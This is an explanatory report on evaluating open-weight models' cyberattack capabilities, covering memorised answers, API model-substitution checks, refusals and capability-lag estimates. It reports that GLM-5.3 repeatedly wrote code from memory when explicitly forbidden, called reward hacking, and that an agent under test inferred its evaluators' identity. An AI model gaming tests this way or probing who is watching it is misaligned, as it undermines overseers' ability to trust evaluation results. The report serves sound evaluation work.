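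Irregular tested longer operations in 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne compares this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which completed nine out of ten, though the tests were not identical. A regulator worried about attacks on whole networks should give this result more weight than the ExploitBench scores. With only 13 scenarios, though, one more success would have raised the completion rate by almost eight percentage points. A scenario was also counted as completed after a single success, so the published result does not measure how reliably the model could repeat it.

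Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags behind in cyberattack differ for similar reasons. CAISI put the lag at around four months, while Epoch AI's estimate was six to seven, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For the older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the UK institute found four to seven months in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

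### Correct answers that should not count

A model can pass a test partly by remembering the material, not only by using the skill being tested. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can look for the flaws by comparing it with the altered version. Irregular reviewed transcripts of the successful runs with the help of an AI agent, and Pogorelec reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of those it examined. The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes supported something the model had already found.

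The model broke no rule in those tests. In other tests, Irregular explicitly forbade the model to write out code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, meaning the model gets the result the test rewards while ignoring the conditions. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is already in the weights.

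Other shortcuts are easier to block. For CyberGym, Z.ai removed the projects' version histories, which can contain the fix for the flaw the model has to find. It also limited the model to the few websites needed to install basic tools. On a test of building whole software projects, Z.ai used fixed rules and an AI judge to catch forbidden downloads.

But a strict check can also reject honest work. In *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says that it replaced the original checks in parts of two other tests with inspection by AI models, because the checks had flagged valid solutions. This may well have been justified, but it means the developer changed the rules for judging its own model. An outside assessor should run both the original check and the replacement, and read the transcripts wherever the results differ.

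Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks. The assessor reads 20 of the 40 successful transcripts and finds that the model broke the rules in four. If the same share holds for the rest, the model solved about 32 tasks properly. The assessor should report both 40 and 32, and read the remaining 20 transcripts before relying on the lower number.

Whether a remembered answer should count depends on the regulator's question. The Japanese institute warned that GLM-5.3 may have been trained on published analyses or attack code for ExploitBench's flaws. A remembered attack works as well as a new one against a system that nobody has updated, so the score is a fair measure of that danger, but it is not evidence that the model can find flaws nobody knows about.

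### Cost, the live service and modified copies

日本時事新聞 reports that the Japanese institute estimated usage fees of $679.28 for running GLM-5.3 once through the 41 ExploitBench tasks, or about $16.57 per task. The run took 74 hours and 28 minutes. Three attempts per task would cost about $2,000, and a set-up error can mean paying for the whole run again. A regulator with its own copy pays for server time instead of tokens. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, a server with eight chips would cost about $2,400 for the same 74 hours. The server can work on many tasks at once, so the cost per task falls if the staff keep it busy. An agency that tests a few models a year will usually do better to rent.

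A private copy may also behave differently from the developer's live service. The service may use extra filters, different instructions or a different numerical precision, and the developer can change any of these without notice. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own API could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. It tested GLM-5.2 without extra safeguards, as someone who downloads the model would normally run it, so its results apply to people who run their own copies. A regulator that wants to know how the model behaves in Z.ai's app has to test the app.

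The results also apply only to the files that CAISI tested. By the time Hugging Face listed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, other people had published 37 quantized versions and three that they had trained further. A quantized version may be slightly weaker than the original, while a retrained one may be much stronger at a particular task, as GLM-5.3 itself was after Z.ai's extra post-training. If the original lacks an ability, the regulator cannot assume that every modified version lacks it too.

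A finding can also be out of date by the time it is published. On October 2, 2026, the Japanese institute reported that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but the weights of GLM-5.3 had already been public for about five weeks. The institute published its new results four weeks later. It could correct its conclusion but not recall the copies of the model downloaded in the meantime. A regulator should therefore state the exact files, settings and date in its finding, and repeat the main tests on the most popular modified versions.

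## Testing a model that is available only through an API

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and said it would release the weights on July 27. Until then, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested the model before the weights were due and published their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on July 23.

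Testing a model while it is available only through an API gives defenders some warning before a release that nobody can reverse. But the assessor depends on computers that someone else runs, and that host chooses the model files and settings and receives every question. CAISI did not have this problem when it tested its own copy of GLM-5.2, because it chose the files and settings itself and Z.ai never saw the questions.

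### Which model is answering

To save money, a host can change a model's behaviour by quantizing it or by sending some requests to a smaller model at busy times. A host can also change the behaviour by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. It listed the change in its public log, but a customer who missed the entry would have gone on testing the replacement under the old name.

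Benchmark scores are a poor way to check which model an API is serving. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that quantized models score almost the same as the originals. Even a different model can go undetected if the benchmark is badly chosen. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reseller whose "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers resembling those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The two models score less than two points apart on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, but on a mathematics competition GPT-4o-mini scores 14.4% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3%.

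Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves. The assessor collects one set of answers from the service and another from a reference, such as a private copy of the released weights. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text and collected about ten continuations of each from both sides, up to 50 tokens long. They then took pairs of continuations of the same fragment and counted the positions where the tokens matched. If both sides run the same model, a pair with one answer from each side should match about as often as a pair from a single side. The test statistic is

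(average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the service) − 2 × (average matches between the two).

If all three averages are 12 positions, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from different sides match in only 9 positions, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether chance could produce a 6, the assessor shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result of 6 or more, the assessor concludes that the two sides differ. Under this rule, about one honest service in twenty will fail.

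The test detected quantized or watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case, using ten answers per fragment. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit parameters from 32-bit ones. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that the output of 11 differed from that of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, who co-wrote the paper, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and adds that Together did not see the results before publication.

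Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates by building six services, three honest and three that secretly used another model. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged an honest service in 4.67% of decisions and missed a substitution in 18.67%. They also tried LLMmap, which sends chosen questions and matches the answers against a database of known models. The corresponding error rates were 3% and 5%, but LLMmap can recognize only models in its database, so it would have been little use for a new model such as Kimi K3.

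A single alarm from either method is weak evidence if substitution is rare. Suppose an assessor uses Model Equality Testing on 100 services, five of which use the wrong model. The test will catch about four of the five and wrongly flag about four of the other 95, so about half the alarms will be false. The assessor can reduce false alarms by repeating the test on flagged services with fresh answers. On average, only about 0.2 of the 95 services using the right model would fail both tests by chance, and each repeat would cost about a dollar.

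A pass is also weak evidence if the host swaps the model for only some requests. The statistic grows with the square of the share of answers that come from the other model, so if one request in five goes to that model, the statistic is on average only 4% of its value under a complete swap. A host could also recognize the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method meant to be harder to evade in these ways. With any method, the assessor should scatter the identity prompts among the real test questions and make them look like ordinary use.

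### Checking for changes without a reference copy

Before a developer releases a model's weights, an assessor has no trusted copy to compare with the service. The assessor can save the service's answers to a fixed set of prompts and, if the developer later releases the weights, run the same prompts on a private copy and compare the answers. Hidden instructions on the service could cause a mismatch even if the model is the same, so the assessor would need to investigate any mismatch.

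The assessor can also check whether the service has changed since an earlier date. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent services the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Almost any change to a model's parameters shifts these probabilities slightly. They checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method requires token probabilities, which only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter return.

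The 2026 method from the same group needs only the first word of each answer. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice, so a tiny change to the model makes it choose the same one every time. If the model has not changed and the tie is even, three answers to a prompt will all start with the same token a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). With five such prompts, this will happen on all five only once in 1,024 checks on average. In a 23-day test on 53 services, the method found eight lasting changes, including Together's redirection of the Mistral model. It failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the first word was hidden too.

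Neither method can distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware or software. An assessor should run a check before, during and after a benchmark, and repeat part of the benchmark if the check detects a change.

### Signatures in the output

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) describes a way to identify a model from the probabilities for a single token. Just before a typical language model produces its output, it scales a list of internal numbers to a fixed length, so every such list is a point on a sphere. The final layer stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, whose exact shape depends on the model's parameters.

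As a two-dimensional example of the check, suppose a model's internal points always have length 1, and its final layer multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 2. The point (0.6, 0.8), whose length is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, produces the output (1.8, 1.6). An assessor who knows the final layer can divide by 3 and 2 to recover a point of length 1. If another model multiplied the same point by 2 and 4, its output would be (1.2, 3.2). Dividing this by 3 and 2 gives (0.4, 1.6), whose length is about 1.65, so the output did not come from the first model.

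Finlayson and colleagues tried the check on open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Outputs were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude, and the check distinguished one model from a version saved slightly earlier in its training. The experiment did not include a host that was trying to deceive the assessor. Changing the parameters or the outputs destroys the signature, so an assessor cannot tell from a failed check which other model is answering.

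The check needs probabilities for thousands of tokens and the parameters of the final layer, both of which an uncooperative developer rarely provides. OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to give any access to the probabilities, and only for a handful of models. An outsider could try to work out the ellipse from the outputs, but Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the queries would cost about $1,000 for one of OpenAI's smallest models and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. The calculation for the larger model would then take thousands of years with current methods. The signature is more promising for a regulator with legal powers. If the European Commission obtained a model's final layer under the AI Act, and the public API returned the probabilities, the Commission could later check whether the API was still running that model.

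The table compares what the methods require. The costs come from the two papers on change detection and cover a year of hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | Compare with | Output needed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | A trusted copy or earlier answers | Text | $146 |
| Token probabilities | Earlier readings | Probabilities of a few tokens | $0.14 |
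| Tied prompts | Earlier answers | First word, including any reasoning | About $2.20 |
| Ellipse signature | The model's final layer | Probabilities of thousands of tokens | No estimate |

### Filters, refusals and hidden instructions

Even when the API serves the right model, a test score reflects the whole service, including any filters and hidden instructions. On three occasions in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X got a version with altered hidden instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

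Refusals are the main problem for a capability test, because an automatic marker usually scores them as failures. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20. It scores 30%, but if it could have solved every task it refused, it would have scored 50%. Leaving out the refused tasks gives 30 of 80, or 37.5%, which is a fair estimate only if the refused tasks were of average difficulty. In a test of dangerous abilities, the refused tasks may well be the hardest, so the assessor should report all three counts and treat 30% as a lower bound.

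The assessor can reword tasks that were refused, or set harmless tasks that need the same skill. Both take expert time, and the new tasks may be easier or harder than the originals. If several companies host the same model, comparing their refusals can help show whether a refusal comes from the model or from one host's filter, but repeating the tests on another host at least doubles the bill.

Hidden settings also make test scores harder to interpret. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* points out that a low score could be due to a substituted model or to a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. An assessor should set every option the API offers and record which settings it does not let them control.

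### The host sees the questions

If the model's host keeps a test question, the developer can train the next model on it. Assessors cannot easily verify a promise not to keep questions, so they should assume that a private question is no longer private once they send it, even if the first score is valid.

In an agent test, the host receives more than the test questions. It also receives the result of every command, which can include file names, network addresses and error messages. In April 2026 UK AISI reported on a test in which it ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A host with access to such a conversation could find out who was testing its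 model and give that customer special treatment. Removing these clues takes engineering work, and the assessor then has to check that the task still runs properly.

An agency can limit how much of a private test it exposes by dividing the questions into batches. With 200 questions, it could send 50 to the API and save 150 for later models or for a private copy of the model. This makes each result less precise. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the standard error rises from 3.5 percentage points with 200 questions to 7.1 with 50.

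The agency can also compare batches to check whether a developer has used the questions. When the next version comes out, the agency can give it the old 50 questions and 50 new ones. If it scores 70% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones, the 20-point gap is about twice its standard error, which is enough to raise suspicion if the two batches were equally hard. By then the agency has used half its questions on one developer. It makes sense to start with public tests, which don't expose any secret questions, and send private questions only if the public results leave an important doubt.

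### Limits on access

A developer can also limit how much anyone can test its model. In UK AISI's simulated corporate network, each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts may use a billion. If an API allowed 100,000 tokens a minute, ten full-length attempts would take almost seven days, the entire time between Kimi K3's launch and the joint report. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, the ten attempts would cost $1,000. The assessor should ask for a higher limit early, though the host may then realize that a large test is coming.

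Sometimes the host runs out of capacity. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. An agency that expects to test a company's next model should open its accounts before the launch. The agency can also save queries by repeating only the tests whose results are still uncertain. UK AISI has published an open-source tool, optstop, for this purpose.

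Hosts can change the rules at any time. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, which raised the cost of monitoring methods that need only one. A host can also close the assessor's account, so the assessor should save every answer as it arrives and run the tests most likely to cause a ban last. If the account is closed before those tests are finished, the most important dangers may go untested.

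An assessor who cannot get an account and buys access from a reseller may end up testing a different model. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models through each of three popular resellers, and 11 of the 24 services failed the LLMmap identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. The official version also complied more often with some harmful requests, so a safety test through the resellers would have made Google's model look safer than it was.

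Many hosts return only the model's answer, not its reasoning. The Japanese institute found its set-up error partly because its logs contained so little of GLM-5.3's reasoning. An assessor who is shown no reasoning can't spot an error that way, and also finds it harder to tell whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out. The assessor can ask for a written explanation with each answer, but the explanation uses more tokens, may change the score and may not match how the model reached the answer.

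### What the Kimi K3 results support

UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3. They said this was "due to the specifics" of its hosting setup and did not explain further. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it also tested software engineering and measured censorship in four languages.

The two tests were ExploitBench and The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, in which an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table gives the results. The decimals and GLM-5.2's code-execution result come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

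| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 did not take full control of a program in any of the 41 tasks, but it may still be able to. If its true success rate on flaws of this kind is p, the chance of 41 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁴¹. That chance is 2.5% when p is 8.6%, which is the upper end of a 95% interval. A model with a true rate of 2% would fail all 41 tasks 44% of the time. The result still shows that Kimi K3 was far behind the American models, which succeeded on almost half the tasks.

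Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the same method gives an interval of 0.3% to 45% for its success rate. An attacker would need about 400 attempts per success at the low end and two or three at the high end. The single success still proves that the model can complete this attack when given initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly protected systems.

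The best American model completed seven attempts, and Kimi K3 completed one. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. For the model that completed six, the figure is about 6%, so the complete attacks alone leave some doubt about whether it is better than Kimi K3. The average step reached is more informative because it also counts partial progress. One of Kimi K3's attempts reached step 32, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15.

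Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain than its gap to the American models. If every ExploitBench task were scored pass or fail, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 10 points. Partial marks make the true standard error smaller, but a 7.8-point lead could still be partly due to chance. Kimi K3 also scored higher than GLM-5.2 on the network test, which makes the ranking more credible. The American models' 44-point lead is more than four times even the 10-point standard error.

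The comparison was also unequal because UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 with its safeguards in place but tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, presumably by arrangement with the developers, since ordinary customers cannot switch them off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the comparison is a reasonable measure of ability. It is a poor guide to what a criminal could do that week, because the public versions of the American models had their safeguards on.

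The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weak at attacks because Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic filters most of it out. A US official had accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic in this way. The test results fit that explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had done little training on attack code.

Moonshot has since released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. An agency can now run the tests that the hosting setup prevented. To bring the upper limit on the rate of full code execution below 1%, it would have to test the model on about 370 different flaws of the same kind and see no successes. Running the same 41 tasks nine times would not be enough, because it would show only how reliably the model fails on those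 41.

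## Turning test scores into a capability level and a lag in months

People who ask for an assessment often want to know how far the model is behind the leaders. CAISI reported on May 1, 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. To get this figure, CAISI combined the model's results on many tests into one capability level, then looked for the date when American models had reached that level.

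### From right and wrong answers to ability

Averaging percentages is a poor way to combine tests, because some tests are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. CAISI instead uses a form of item response theory (IRT), which exam designers developed to compare students who had sat different papers. In the version CAISI chose, each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

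p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, so a fixed increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

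Nobody knows the models' abilities or the tests' difficulties beforehand, so a program estimates both from the same results. Suppose model A solves 80% of an easy test and 50% of a hard one, and the tasks within each test are equally difficult. Its odds of solving a task are 4 to 1 on the easy test and 1 to 1 on the hard one, so the hard test reduces the odds by a factor of four. Model B has taken only the hard test and solved 20% of it, or odds of 1 to 4. Its odds on the easy test should be four times better, or 1 to 1, so it would probably solve half of that test. Real results don't fit together this neatly, so the program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results.

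CAISI's fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains: cyberattack, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The domains had equal weight, as did the benchmarks within each domain. This stops a benchmark with hundreds of tasks from outweighing one with 30 in the same domain, but it gives a lot of weight to a benchmark that is the only one in its domain. CAISI lists only one test of abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-2. If the fit included no others, ARC-AGI-2 counted for as much as all the mathematics tests together.

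Even with equal weights, some tests affect the result more than others. A question that a model has a 97% chance of solving provides about a ninth as much information about the model's ability as one it has a 50% chance of solving. V4 scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics tests, so the harder tests must have affected its level most.

### A gap of 460 points

CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1260. The difference in odds is therefore a factor of

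10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14.

On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. On easier or harder tasks, the same gap in points means a different gap in success rates.

| Task | V4's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 43% |
| Medium | 50% | 93% |
| Easy | 95% | 99.6% |

On a test made up of these three tasks, V4 would average 50% and GPT-5.5 about 79%. The odds calculated from those averages differ by a factor of less than four, although the factor is 14 on each task. Mixing easy and hard tasks also shrinks the difference in odds on real benchmarks. On PortBench, for example, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, so their odds differ by a factor of about 4.5.

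CAISI's 95% interval for each model's level is ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the interval for the difference is ±√(28² + 28²) ≈ ±40 points, which puts GPT-5.5's lead between 420 and 500 points, or a factor of 11 to 18 in odds. A lead that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The fitting method can also add errors. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated test results under 18,000 sets of conditions, using patterns from six common benchmarks. They found that the estimation tools that can handle large benchmarks may rank models unreliably when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly distributed. CAISI had 35 models, while a school exam can have thousands of students. The simulations did not test CAISI's fit, but they are a good reason to repeat it with a second estimation tool.

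### From points to months

To find the lag, CAISI plots each model's level against its release date, then fits one straight line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. A model counts as leading if it beat every earlier model from its country. The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart between a Chinese model and the date when American models were at the same level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, roughly eight months before V4.

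Developers release models in jumps, so a lagging model's score rarely matches a leading model's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lag anyway. Suppose the leaders reached 700 points in May and 850 in September, and a rival reaches 800 the following April. The rival is seven months behind the leading model just above it and 11 months behind the one just below it. A straight line between the two leading models passes 800 in late July, which makes the lag a little over eight months. scaling01 prefers fitted lines. An assessor should always report which method produced the number.

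If GPT-5's level was also about 800, the American lead models gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, the interval of 28 points equals only about half a month of progress. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in measuring V4's level with the tests CAISI chose. It leaves out the much larger uncertainty about how the level would change with other tests.

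### The developer's tests and CAISI's tests

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 looked level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, rather than with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Changing the tests therefore changed the lag by six months, far more than the half-month that the interval suggests. The table gives CAISI's scores.

| Benchmark | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | V4's gap to GPT-5.5 |
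|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% | 39 points |
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 44% | 60% | 78% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Held out | 46% | 63% | 79% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% | 5 |
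| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |

V4 is at most seven points behind GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests, and it beats Opus 4.6 on four of those six. Almost all of the lag comes from the other three tests, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report. Two of those three are held-out benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions private.

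The main objection to CAISI's result is that neither DeepSeek nor a regulator in a third country can rerun PortBench to check DeepSeek's score. Outsiders have to trust CAISI, whose parent department had already used an earlier evaluation to celebrate American dominance.

CAISI replies that it committed to the whole set of tests in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 did well. But it could still have designed the set around kinds of task at which Chinese models were already known to be weak, and outsiders can't verify when it made the commitment. An agency could make the timing verifiable by publishing a checksum of its test list and questions beforehand and releasing the list with the results.

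Two results in the table also make the objection less serious. An outside organization, the ARC Prize Foundation, wrote ARC-AGI-2, and V4's gap on that test is almost the same as on CAISI's own PortBench. The largest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which uses public challenges. That figure is less reliable, though, because V4 attempted only some of the tasks and CAISI used the IRT model to estimate its score on the whole set.

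In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models through cloud APIs, so an American developer might have been able to train a later model on the PortBench questions, while DeepSeek could not. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but an agency should replace its private questions regularly to keep comparisons fair.

### Contamination

CAISI also has reason to distrust the public tests because their questions and answers circulate online, and a developer can collect them in its training data by accident or on purpose. Suppose a model could solve half of a test's questions without having seen the answers, but it has memorized the answers to 40% of them. It gets those 40% right and half of the remaining 60%, so it scores 70%. If all the questions are equally difficult, the higher score adds 147 points on CAISI's scale. At 54 points a month, a model with this advantage on every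 test would look almost three months more advanced than it is.

American developers can also train on public questions, so contamination distorts a comparison only if it helps one model more than another. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks open-weight developers may tune their models harder for public benchmarks. V4's results fit this pattern, but CAISI did not show that V4 had seen any particular question.

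V4 is seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and 34 points behind on PortBench, a private one. Contamination could produce this pattern, but so could a real weakness at rewriting whole programs, since PortBench tests that skill while SWE-Bench Verified asks for repairs to existing programs. To separate the two explanations, an assessor could write new repair tasks in the style of SWE-Bench Verified and give them to both models. If V4's score fell much further than GPT-5.5's, contamination or tuning for the public test would be the more likely cause. If both scores stayed about the same, V4 would probably be weaker at the kind of work in PortBench.

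### The UK institute's estimate for cyberattack

In July 2026 AISI, the UK institute, estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyberattack capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It matched models directly rather than fitting a common scale. Part of the evidence came from 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technically minded beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The rest of the evidence came from simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones.

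Both ends of the estimate come from GLM-5.2, which matched a model four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on The Last Ones. V4 gave a wider spread. On the short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading models in cyberattack even when new. V4's lag on long attacks was therefore at least seven months, which is outside the range for short tasks and close to CAISI's overall figure.

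AISI gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The true lag may therefore be a little shorter.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

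A regulator without its own test results can use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from benchmark scores that it collects or measures itself. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the method's development.

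CAISI fits a difficulty for every task, but Epoch AI usually has only one percentage for a whole benchmark. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and each model a capability C:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A test's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning test of the same difficulty with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to the test's difficulty, while WeirdML can compare models across a wider range. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A model needs at least four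 scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

Epoch AI gives more weight to benchmarks that provide more information about general capability, whereas CAISI gives each domain an equal share. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only their best. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that it reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but that it will still overestimate models whose developers have tuned them for the benchmarks.

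Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of repeated fits to resampled data. If Epoch AI had instead required it to have the higher best estimate, the lag would have been six months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have recently improved by 14 points a year. Dividing the gap by that rate gives a third estimate of almost seven months.

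All three figures are shorter than CAISI's eight months for V4, partly because they average over several open-weight models. The choice of tests probably matters too. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks. For Chinese models, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

The index also gives wider intervals than CAISI does. Epoch AI put the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 points in May, with a 90% interval from 148.4 to 159.3. At 14 points a year, that interval covers about nine months of progress. Comparisons between two models are more precise than the interval suggests, because much of the uncertainty shifts both scores in the same direction.

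### When "months behind" misleads

The CAISI and Epoch AI scales both reduce a model to one number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. They found that Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test that uses images, where Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted.

The problem is worse when a lagging model leads in one field. In December 2025, CAISI published scores comparing Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5 by domain. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%, and the two were within a point on a broad test of knowledge. On the hacking test Cybench, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. An average lag would be wrong for both mathematics and hacking. Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2 Thinking, trailed far behind in cyberattack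 but beat the leading American models at building web pages and other user interfaces in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The ECI would not show this lead because it leaves out rankings like Arena's, which are not scores between 0% and 100%.

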